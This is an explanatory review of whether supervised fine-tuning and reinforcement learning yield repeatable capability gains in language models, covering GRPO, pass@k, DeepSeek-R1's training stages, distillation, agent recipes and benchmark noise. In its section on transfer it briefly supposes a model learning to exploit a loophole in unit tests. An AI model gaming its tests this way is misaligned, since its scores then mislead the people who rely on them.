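# Do Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning Yield Repeatable Capability Gains in Language Models?

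## Post-training and what a repeatable gain is

Developers first pre-train a large language model to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of documents. Post-training covers everything after that, chiefly supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores on its own attempts. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes most of the gains that users now see to post-training. A developer who reports such a gain has obtained it at least once, with one model and one set of tasks. Whether it would recur can depend on what changes between the first occasion and the next.

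### What pre-training leaves behind

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text, until it reaches a stop marker or a length limit. The probability of a whole text, made up of the tokens $w_1$ to $w_n$, is therefore a product with one factor for each step:

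$$P_\theta(\text{text}) = P_\theta(w_1)\cdot P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdot P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1 w_2)\cdots P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1 w_2 \cdots w_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Since every step is a random draw, the same prompt yields different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much the answers vary. A low temperature favours the most likely tokens, and raising it increases the chance of drawing unlikely ones.

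Pre-training adjusts $\theta$ to make the training text probable, by minimising the sum of $-\log P_\theta$ over the tokens that actually come next. The result is a base model, a term also used more loosely for the model before whichever post-training step is under discussion. A base model in the strict sense continues documents. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order and a calendar note about the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered the same prompt in two sentences and stopped. Both models could supply the fact, but the base model continued the text rather than just answering.

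Base models may already have been trained on worked solutions, though. Pre-training text contains a good deal of mathematics and code, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on a much-copied reasoning model, acknowledges that its base model's web data also included answers written by OpenAI's models. Many developers also add mid-training, which is continued next-token training on selected data between pre-training and post-training. So two base models of equal size can differ considerably before post-training starts.

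### Supervised fine-tuning and distillation

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the pre-training loss and changes the data. The developer collects pairs of a prompt $x$ and a good answer $y$, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{examples}}\big[\log P_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

For each example, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer and adjusts the weights to raise it. At every position, the model is trained to predict the next token from the example's text up to that point, rather than from an answer it generated itself.

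An early case shows how much a change of training data can affect performance. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) tested OpenAI models on HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems with unit tests. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model solved none of them in a single attempt. It solved 28.8% after training on 100 billion tokens of public code (closer to what developers now call mid-training), and 37.7% after further fine-tuning on correct standalone functions, which is SFT in the narrow sense.

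SFT computes the loss the same way whether people wrote the answers, a program filtered them from the model's own output, or another model supplied them. Distillation is training on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The student can learn from the teacher's finished text or, in the older technical sense, from the full set of probabilities the teacher assigns at each token. The source of the answers matters a great deal for how far developers can repeat a gain. They can repeat a distillation gain on one small model after another, but only while some teacher is ahead of the student, so distillation helps weaker models approach the frontier more readily than it advances the frontier.

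### Preference training and verifiable rewards

Preference training uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or a model judged better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit a reward model that predicts these judgements, then train the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs. Lambert thinks this stage mostly changes style, with a smaller gain in capabilities.

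Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a checker, a function that verifies the model's output. *Tulu 3* (2024), a published post-training recipe, introduced the name. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the final answer with the known one; for a programming task, it runs unit tests. A task, its setting and its checker together make up an environment. *Tulu 3*'s order of SFT, then DPO, then RLVR is still in use, for example in the models trained for *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for detecting which texts a model has trained on.

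Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, describe reinforcement learning (RL) as a loop: take a prompt, sample responses from the model, give each a score, and adjust the weights to favour what scored well. One complete attempt is a rollout. In the vocabulary of RL, the model is a policy, written $\pi_\theta$, the text so far is the state, and each new token is an action. The training aims at

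$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

which is, in slightly different notation, the form that *DéjàQ* (2026), a paper on generating training problems, gives for RLVR. The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct rollout and 0 for an incorrect one. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model at the start of RL. It is zero when the two agree, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away.

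Unlike in SFT, the model being trained generates the data. Nobody has to write solutions, which saves a lot of work when answers are easier to check than to produce. But the method has nothing to reinforce until the model produces a success, so it would be hopeless to start from random weights and reward only complete solutions. It works for language models because, as Clay and colleagues stress, pre-training has already put some probability on useful responses.

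### The group-relative update

The objective does not specify how to turn a batch of 0-or-1 rewards into a weight update. The algorithm needs an estimate of the expected reward on each problem, so that success on a hard problem counts for more than success on an easy one. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains a second network of about the same size as the model to predict this reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the second network and uses the average reward of several rollouts on the same problem instead. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), most RLVR systems had adopted GRPO.

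For a question $q$, the program samples a group of $G$ rollouts $o_1, \dots, o_G$ from the current weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$, checks each one, and computes an advantage for each:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

It then adjusts $\theta$ to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\!\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

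The ratio $\rho_i$ measures how much likelier the new weights make rollout $i$ than the old weights did.

Suppose the model generates eight rollouts for a problem and two are correct. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.43$. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of $0.75/0.43 \approx +1.73$, and each incorrect one gets $-0.25/0.43 \approx -0.58$. The update raises the probability of the correct rollouts and lowers that of the incorrect ones, and each correct rollout has three times the weight of an incorrect one. Clipping limits the size of the update. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a correct rollout stops contributing to the gradient once it is 1.2 times as likely as it was when sampled. The program then samples new rollouts and repeats the process.

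All the tokens in a rollout share its advantage, so training reinforces a correct answer reached through bad reasoning as much as a sound derivation. Similarly, if a rollout fails because of a mistake after nine good steps, training discourages those steps along with the mistake. If all eight rollouts fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the question contributes no reward signal. This happens less often with larger groups. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 rollouts per question, while *DeepSeek-R1* sampled 16 for each of the 32 questions in a training step.

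### Counting successes: pass@1 and pass@k

How often a model succeeds depends on how many attempts it gets. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct, and pass@1 is ordinary single-attempt accuracy. For one problem that the model solves with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

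Chen and colleagues display three HumanEval problems that their 12-billion-parameter Codex model solved with probabilities 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. The formula gives:

| Chance of success per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% |

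Over the whole benchmark the same model went from 28.8% with one attempt to 70.2% with a hundred.

In practice $p$ has to be estimated, and putting the estimate into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues instead draw $n \geq k$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ includes a success. For a hard problem with one success in 200 attempts, this method gives a pass@100 of 50%, while the plug-in formula gives 39%. The best sampling temperature also depends on $k$. For one of their smaller models it was 0.2 for a single attempt and 0.8 for a hundred, because varied attempts help only when there are many of them. A comparison of two models at large $k$ can therefore depend partly on how the experimenters sampled.

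Pass@k also assumes that a correct attempt can be identified. The fine-tuned version of Codex solved 77.5% of problems within 100 attempts when unit tests were used to check them. When Chen and colleagues instead chose one attempt without the tests, by highest average token log-probability, the model solved 44.5%. For a user who can't check answers, raising the chance of solving a problem on a single attempt from 0.17 to 0.9 is a large improvement, even though pass@100 barely changes.

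The formula also applies to training. A group of eight rollouts contains at least one success with probability $1-(1-p)^8$, or about 4% for the problem with $p = 0.005$. In the other 96% of groups, the model learns nothing from that question.

### Elicitation and creation

A rise in pass@1 may reflect elicitation, where training makes reliable something the base model already did occasionally, or creation, where training adds something the base model could not have done in any feasible number of attempts. Researchers disagree about which of these RL mostly does.

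Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, try to make the distinction usable. A language model gives some nonzero probability to practically any string of tokens, so asking whether the base model could have produced a solution at all doesn't separate the two cases. Li and Liu instead define a model's accessible support as the set of behaviours it can practically produce under finite budgets for sampling, search and optimisation. Post-training elicits capabilities when it shifts probability within that set and creates them when it changes the set.

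The objective given earlier shows how strong elicitation can be. If training reached its exact optimum, the new policy would be the old one reweighted:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.2$ the factor is about 148, which would raise the chance of solving a problem from 0.5% to 43%, or from 17% to 97%. A solution with a starting chance of one in a million would reach only 0.015%. Gains like the first two could raise a benchmark score sharply, even though the base model already gave those correct answers occasionally. A smaller $\beta$ increases the factor in theory, but training still has to sample a rare success before it can reinforce it.

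Li and Liu argue that the choice between SFT and RL does not by itself determine whether training creates new behaviour or amplifies existing behaviour. SFT on a stronger model's solutions can add behaviour that the student would never have sampled, while RL held close to its reference model may only amplify what the model already does. They expect new behaviour mainly when the pipeline changes how the model generates attempts, for instance through search that keeps promising partial solutions, rewards for intermediate steps, or tools that bring in outside information. Their typical case is a long solution whose intermediate steps are each unlikely, so ordinary sampling almost never completes it.

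The definition's weakness is that it depends on the sampling budget. A solution with probability one in a million is unlikely to appear in a thousand samples but very likely to appear in ten million. Li and Liu concede that accessible support has no unique estimator and depends on the decoding method and the compute available. So a claim that training created a capability means little without the number of attempts the base model was allowed. The distinction can also be overstated, since making a one-in-a-million solution routine is about as useful in practice as creating it.

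Lambert long defended the elicitation view, which holds that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has. He compared the base model to a racing car's chassis, since a team gains most of its speed during the season by improving the parts around the chassis. As an example, he cited OLMoE Instruct, a small open model. Its average score on popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised the post-training and left most of the pre-training unchanged. He now thinks the view probably holds only for light post-training and applies less to frontier models, where RL uses a growing share of the compute.

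### Four questions about a gain

In the simplest sense, a gain is repeatable if the same developer gets it again by training the same model on the same data. The runs differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the order of the training examples and the tokens drawn in each rollout. Lambert distinguishes evaluation noise, which is the variation in score when one finished model retakes the same test, from training noise, which is the variation between training runs. The Olmo 3 team, which develops an open model family, evaluated 14 models three times each and found a standard deviation of 1.48 points on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 0.25 on the mathematics benchmark MATH. A one-point gain on GPQA from a single evaluation could therefore easily be luck. More testing reduces evaluation noise, but measuring training noise requires training the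 model again. Lambert advises teams to run several seeds of their best settings to get the strongest model possible. The published score of a model chosen this way will tend to be higher than the score from a new run.

A gain may also have to be repeatable with a different base model or in a different laboratory. The Olmo 3 team reports having to search for suitable training settings for each base model, because the theory of post-training gives little guidance, and Lambert says that developing a recipe takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. A failed replication is therefore hard to interpret, since an outside group that copies the published settings onto another model without that search may fail even though the method is sound. Success on a single family of models is also hard to interpret, because it may owe more to that family's pre-training data than to the recipe.

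For further progress, it matters whether the gain continues when developers apply more of the same training. After the first release of Olmo 3, its developers extended their best RL run by 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the improved model as Olmo 3.1. The improvement shows that the original run of about five days had not reached the limit of what this training could achieve, but not where that limit is. If RL only elicits abilities, by making reliable what the base model can already do, gains on a fixed set of tasks should flatten once the model solves the problems within the base model's reach nearly every time. Further progress would then require a better base model. If RL creates new abilities, gains would have no such fixed limit.

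A fourth question is whether gains transfer to tasks outside the training set. *DeepSeekMath* applied RL only to questions related to GSM8K and MATH, two English-language sets. Accuracy rose from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, and from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese-language mathematics benchmark not used in the RL. The gain therefore transferred, though to a closely related task. Transfer is a separate question because of reward gaming, which is scoring well on the training or test measure without doing the intended task. A model that learns to exploit a loophole in a set of unit tests could do so on every seed and from every base model, and more thoroughly the longer it trains. Its score would be repeatable in all three senses, but the exploit would not help on a task whose tests lack the loophole.

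## Gains reported in published training recipes

The most direct evidence about these gains comes from developers' own reports. Some give a model's score before and after each stage of post-training, so readers can separate what SFT added from what RL added. Others leave out the starting score, so readers must infer the gain from a related model.

### Early recipes, 2023 and 2024

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (*LIMA*, 2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on only 1,000 carefully chosen prompts and answers, with no RL. Human judges often liked its answers as much as those of far more heavily trained commercial models. The team concluded that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge in pre-training and that fine-tuning mostly teaches it format and style. But their main test measured preference, and a judge can prefer a well-laid-out answer without knowing whether it is right.

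In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated the results highly, but on benchmarks with right and wrong answers the models closed little of the gap to ChatGPT, except on the kinds of task that the copied answers covered. The models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge. Starting from a stronger base model helped more than adding imitation data.

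In 2024 *Tulu 3* released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) after each stage of SFT, preference training and RLVR, so the effect of each stage can be measured separately. Preference training raised the average score more than RLVR did. This is only weak evidence against RL, because RLVR was a short final stage aimed mainly at mathematics problems and at instructions that a program can check the model has followed.

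### R1-Zero: reinforcement learning straight from the base model

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a much larger gain from RL in January 2025 and published the peer-reviewed account in *Nature* that September. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, started from DeepSeek-V3-Base and skipped SFT because they suspected that human solutions would narrow what the model tried. They used a short template to prompt the model to write its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to a correct result and proper use of the tags, and did not depend on how the model reasoned.

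Training ran for 10,400 steps of GRPO. The longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1*, gives a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.001, and the developers replaced the reference model with the latest weights every 400 steps. In the idealised formula for reweighting a base model, that $\beta$ would multiply the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1000}$, so the penalty put practically no limit on how far the model could move. Progress depended instead on whether any of the 16 rollouts on a question succeeded.

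Guo and colleagues tracked the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a US mathematics competition for high-school students. Single-attempt accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts raised it to 86.7%. AIME scores are noisy because the competition has so few problems, but noise could hardly account for a rise of 62 points.

It is harder to tell what kind of gain this was. A starting average of 15.6% could mean that the base model solved every problem about one time in six, or that it solved a few reliably and the rest never. In the first case, RL only had to make existing successes more frequent. *DeepSeek-R1* reports accuracy on the MATH benchmark by difficulty level. Accuracy on the easier problems reached 90–95% early in training and stayed there, while accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. The model was therefore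 solving even the hardest problems more than half the time at the start, and much of the improvement on them was in reliability.

The model's responses also grew much longer during training. At step 8,200 the developers doubled the maximum rollout length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. The word "wait", which often marks where the model rechecks its work, was nearly absent early on and became frequent only after step 8,000. Part of the gain therefore came from inference scaling, which means spending more tokens on each problem.

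More tokens alone would not have produced this gain, at least in a model without RL training. When DeepSeek took a majority vote over 64 attempts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4o's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. The comparison is loose because GPT-4o had a different base model, but it suggests that RL taught the trained model to use a long attempt well.

The developers may also have tuned their recipe to the test, since AIME was the main validation set on which they judged their experiments. To keep test problems out of the training data, they removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with an evaluation question, about six million texts in mathematics alone. They acknowledge that this filter misses paraphrases. AIME 2025 is a better check because it took place after training. The finished R1 model solved 75% of it, against 79.8% of the 2024 problems. DeepSeek-V3,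 a conventional chat model built on the same base, averaged 3.3 problems out of 15, or 22%. Most of the gain therefore remained on questions that neither the model nor its developers could have seen.

### What each stage added to R1

R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, DeepSeek built R1 in four stages and saved a checkpoint after each. Guo and colleagues call these checkpoints Dev1, Dev2, Dev3 and R1.

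To make Dev1, the developers sampled solutions from R1-Zero, kept the correct and readable ones, and had human annotators and DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in a more natural style. They then fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of these examples. RL on reasoning tasks turned Dev1 into Dev2. Next, they collected about 600,000 correct reasoning samples from the RL-trained model, added about 200,000 samples for other tasks such as writing and translation, and fine-tuned the original base model on all of them to get Dev3. A last round of RL, using both checkers and reward models, produced R1.

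On AIME 2024, the four checkpoints scored 59.0%, 74.0%, 78.1% and 79.8%. The first RL stage therefore added 15 points to a model that SFT had already improved a great deal. Perhaps more surprisingly, Dev3 reached 78.1% by SFT alone, starting from the same base model that had scored 15.6% at the beginning of R1-Zero's training. Once RL has found good solutions, SFT can apparently transfer almost the whole gain to a fresh copy of the base model. Anyone who has the data can then repeat the gain easily, but producing that data requires running RL first.

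The last stage mainly improved general helpfulness and hardly changed mathematics scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where another language model compares answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 62.1 to 87.6. Guo and colleagues attribute the small gain in mathematics to the amount of reasoning RL in the earlier stages.

Some scores fell between R1-Zero and R1. R1-Zero solved 88.1% of the problems from a 2024 Chinese mathematics olympiad, while R1 solved 78.8%. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero scored 75.8% and R1 scored 71.5%. Making the model readable and pleasant to use may have reduced its accuracy, but so many things changed between the two models that the cause is uncertain.

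Software engineering improved much less than competition mathematics. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to fix real bugs in Python projects, R1 scored 49.2% and DeepSeek-V3 scored 42.0%. The developers had applied little RL to such tasks because running the tests took too long. They predicted that more RL would help but had not yet shown it.

### Why small sets of examples worked for reasoning

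Dev1's 59% came from a few thousand examples. Two other papers, both from early 2025, also reported large gains on AIME 2024, with even fewer examples. Both fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. *s1*, by Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, used 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Google model, and *LIMO*, by Ye, Huang and colleagues, used fewer than 1,000 problems. Two years earlier, Gudibande and colleagues had used far more imitation data and found little improvement in ability.

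By 2025, base models were pre-trained on much more mathematics and code, so they already had most of the knowledge that a competition problem requires. Ye and colleagues checked this by training an older Qwen model on the same examples, and it performed far worse than the newer one. A small set of examples can teach a model to apply the mathematics it knows, but can't make up for mathematics missing from its pre-training.

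The newer examples also contain the work behind the answer, including checks, abandoned attempts and corrections, whereas a ChatGPT answer from 2023 was mostly a finished product. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that human-written solutions often leave out these steps. The mathematics examples in DeepSeek's SFT data average about 6,100 tokens. A student model that learns to produce such text also learns to use many more tokens on a problem, so it benefits from inference scaling as well as from whatever else the examples teach.

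The tests differed too. Gudibande and colleagues looked for general improvement from general conversation data, and still found gains on tasks the data covered. The 2025 teams trained on competition problems and measured mostly on mathematics. The two sets of results therefore conflict less than they appear to. In both, a modest amount of SFT improved a model on the kind of task it was trained on, provided the model already had the underlying knowledge.

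These gains still depended on a teacher model. Dev1 learned from R1-Zero, which had been trained with RL from the same base model, so in this case each step can be traced. RL produced R1-Zero, and training on a few thousand of its solutions, after they were rewritten, produced most of the gain.

### Distillation across model families

DeepSeek also fine-tuned four of Alibaba's Qwen models and two of Meta's Llama models on its 800,000 examples, without RL. On AIME 2024, the Qwen models scored 28.9% at 1.5 billion parameters, 55.5% at 7 billion, 69.7% at 14 billion and 72.6% at 32 billion. The Llama models scored 50.4% at 8 billion and 70.0% at 70 billion.

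These results suggest that the recipe does not depend on one model family. However, the table in *DeepSeek-R1* gives no scores for the six starting models. It compares the distilled models with GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 9.3% and 16.0% on the same test. The table shows that the distilled models are strong for their size, but not how much of that strength came from the fine-tuning. The smallest distilled Qwen models started from versions that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics, and the largest distilled Llama model started from one that Meta had already post-trained.

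The improvement was also uneven. The 1.5-billion-parameter student model easily beat GPT-4o in mathematics but scored only 16.9% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming-contest problems, compared with 32.9% for GPT-4o.

DeepSeek compared distillation with RL directly on one base model, Qwen2.5-32B. After more than 10,000 steps of RL on mathematics, code and science questions, the model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, against 72.6% for the same base after distillation. The RL version also scored lower on the other three benchmarks. For a developer with access to a strong teacher model, distillation was both cheaper and better. The comparison doesn't show that RL had reached its limit on this model, since DeepSeek reports only one run and no attempt to extend it.

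In DeepSeek's early experiments, RL on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on AIME. The models' answers grew longer and more repetitive without becoming more accurate. DeepSeek saw substantial gains only after moving to models with 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters, and concluded that RL from a base model works only if that model is sufficiently capable.

Size can't be the whole explanation, because in the same paper RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, reached 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025. The paper gives no score for the base model, so the nearest comparison is Alibaba's own post-trained version, which scored 7.9% and 4.6%. DeepSeek chose this model because Alibaba had released it before OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, so its training data could hardly have contained the output of such models. For a 7-billion-parameter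 model, training data seems to matter at least as much as size.

### Training agents in 2026

By 2026 open projects had moved beyond competition problems to apply the same methods to agents, which are models that carry out a task on a computer by issuing commands over many turns. In *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tried more than 100 variations of a recipe on models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and published enough of them to show how often a change failed to help.

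Their main result came from SFT alone. They trained Qwen3-32B on 100,000 recorded attempts by a teacher model, the open-weight GLM-4.7. Its score rose from 29.1% to 54.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 7.5% to 26.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The team had set aside five other benchmarks until the recipe was final, and the trained model beat the starting model on all five, though the gain on Aider Polyglot, a code-editing test, was small (28.9% to 32.4%). Holding back benchmarks partly addresses the concern that developers choose tests on which their models do well.

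The gains depended heavily on the training data. The team compared 95 sources of tasks by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a smaller model, on 10,000 examples from each, with the same training settings. The resulting models scored between 0.4% and 10.9% on Terminal-Bench, and the worst source left the model no better on average than before training. A stronger teacher did not always produce better models. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex scored highest of the five candidate teachers on the benchmarks, but the models trained on its outputs did worst, averaging 11.9% against 18.2% for those trained on GLM-4.7's. Another laboratory that uses a stronger teacher for SFT may therefore get a smaller gain.

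Raoof and colleagues also ran RL on the 8-billion-parameter model. On a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, the untrained model solved 5.3% of tasks. SFT raised this to 23.7%, and RL after SFT raised it to 35.7%. When they applied RL without SFT, the model solved only 1.0%, probably because the untrained model completed too few tasks for RL to be effective.

Part of the SFT gain probably comes from familiarity with the harness, the program that passes an agent's commands to the computer and returns the results. Untrained Qwen3-8B did very badly in the team's standard harness but solved 13.2% of the full SWE-bench Verified set in the best harness they tried for it. Some of the rise from 5.3% to 23.7% may therefore reflect learning to use one particular harness, which is useful but less than a new ability to fix bugs.

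The RL result is the best of eight runs, which used the same settings and the same SFT model but different training tasks. The SFT model averaged 15.1% over three benchmarks. The best run reached 21.7% and the second best 17.4%. The other six scored between 14.1% and 16.2%, differing from the SFT model by less than the 2.0 points that Raoof and colleagues found between repeated runs. One of those six improved greatly on its training tasks, with average reward rising from about 0.21 to 0.46, but its benchmark average rose by only half a point. If the team had published only the best run, RL would have looked much more reliable than it was.

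The winning run, which combined SFT and RL, averaged 27.9% over seven benchmarks with only 10,000 examples and 5,000 RL tasks. The team's own 8-billion-parameter model, trained on 100,000 SFT examples without RL, averaged 27.4%. In this case, RL substituted for a lot of imitation data but did not produce a clearly higher score.

The table below lists the scores that can be compared between one training stage and the next, and some that lack a starting score.

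| Model | Starting point | Stage | Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | DeepSeek-V3-Base | RL | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 77.9% |
| R1 Dev1 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT, a few thousand examples | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 59.0% |
| R1 Dev2 | R1 Dev1 | RL | AIME 2024 | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| R1 Dev3 | DeepSeek-V3-Base | SFT, about 800,000 examples | AIME 2024 | 15.6% | 78.1% |
| R1 | R1 Dev3 | RL with mixed rewards | AIME 2024 | 78.1% | 79.8% |
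| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | SFT on R1 data | AIME 2024 | not given | 72.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Zero | Qwen2.5-32B | RL | AIME 2024 | not given | 47.0% |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | Qwen2-Math-7B | RL | AIME 2024 | not given | 22.3% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Qwen3-32B | SFT, 100,000 examples | SWE-bench Verified | 29.1% | 54.0% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | Qwen3-32B | SFT, 100,000 examples | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5% | 26.2% |
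| OT-Agent-ColdSFT | Qwen3-8B | SFT | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 5.3% | 23.7% |
| OT-Agent-ColdSFT+RL | OT-Agent-ColdSFT | RL, best of eight runs | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 23.7% | 35.7% |
| RL without SFT | Qwen3-8B | RL | SWE-bench Verified, 100 tasks | 5.3% | 1.0% |

The 15.6% AIME score for DeepSeek-V3-Base is the first point on R1-Zero's training curve. DeepSeek's table of final results has no AIME score for the base model, so the rows for Dev1 and Dev3 use that starting value and are slightly less reliable than the others.

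### Many developers, many changes at once

The main evidence that these gains are repeatable is that many groups have reported them. Raoof and colleagues tested five models that other projects had trained from Qwen3-32B, three with SFT and two with RL. All five averaged higher than the original model across seven benchmarks, scoring between 26.7% and 40.9% compared with its 22.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, the two RL models had risen from 29.1% to 39.4% and 42.2%. Chance is unlikely to explain improvements in all five projects. But four of the five models scored below the original on Aider Polyglot, which suggests that the gains are repeatable on tasks like those in training and can come with losses on others.

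R1 spread quickly, and a researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called it "quite influential" among people who apply RL to language models. Adoption is weaker evidence than a successful rerun, because groups that tried the method and failed had less reason to publish. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* reports that DeepSeek let scientists outside the company examine its models for the *Nature* publication. Such an examination can confirm a finished model's score, but not whether a second run of 10,400 steps would have ended in the same place.

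Other developers have released models in ways that let outsiders examine the training stages. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one line of models trained with SFT, then preference tuning, then RL, and a separate experiment that applies RL directly to the base model. *MiMo 7B RL* reports that Xiaomi, a Chinese electronics company, released four versions of a 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, the SFT model, and a model trained with RL from each. Anyone can test all four under the same conditions, which is safer than comparing scores from different reports.

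Even so, a fair comparison of MiMo's stages would not show how much RL would improve another model. *MiMo* (2025) explains that the developers designed the pre-training to strengthen reasoning, using a special three-phase data mixture, before running RL on 130,000 mathematics and programming problems. They say the base model has exceptional potential for reasoning. If they are right, some of the apparent RL gain comes from pre-training, and the same RL would improve an ordinary base model less.

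The effects of SFT and RL are even harder to separate in newer recipes. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) introduces a method in which Xiaomi trains several specialist teachers, for instance by large-scale RL in one field each, and then distils them into a single model. Xiaomi's *MiMo V2.5* lists RL and this kind of distillation as one stage. The SFT stage before it also extends the model's context window from 32,000 tokens to a million. Comparing scores before and after such a stage would measure only the combined effect. Isolating RL's contribution would require training the model again without it, which is expensive at this scale.

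## Repeat runs, re-evaluations and controls

Most published recipes report gains from a single training run, so part of any gain could be evaluation noise or training noise. Anyone with the released weights can measure evaluation noise by repeating the test. There is much less evidence about training noise, because measuring it means paying for another training run.

A gain that appears in every rerun may not have the cause the model's developers propose. Some researchers have therefore trained models with random or wrong rewards to see how much of the gain remains.

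### How much luck a small test allows

AIME, the competition behind many of the headline results, has 30 problems a year. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving each one. Its score then varies like the share of heads in 30 tosses of a biased coin, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{30}} \approx 0.084$$

or about 8 points. Roughly one run in three would land further than that from the true 30%. Averaging ten runs divides the figure by $\sqrt{10}$ and brings it down to 2.6 points. A comparison of two models is noisier, since both scores vary. With one run each, the difference between two such models has a standard deviation of almost 12 points, and with ten runs each it has one of 3.7.

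Real problems differ in difficulty, which makes the noise smaller. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$, and $\bar p$ is the average over $n$ problems, then

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i} p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{\bar p(1-\bar p) - \text{Var}(p_i)}{n}$$

A problem that the model always or never solves adds nothing to the variance between runs. If a model always solves 6 of the 30 problems, never solves 18, and solves each of the other 6 half the time, its average is still 30%, but its standard deviation is only 4.1 points.

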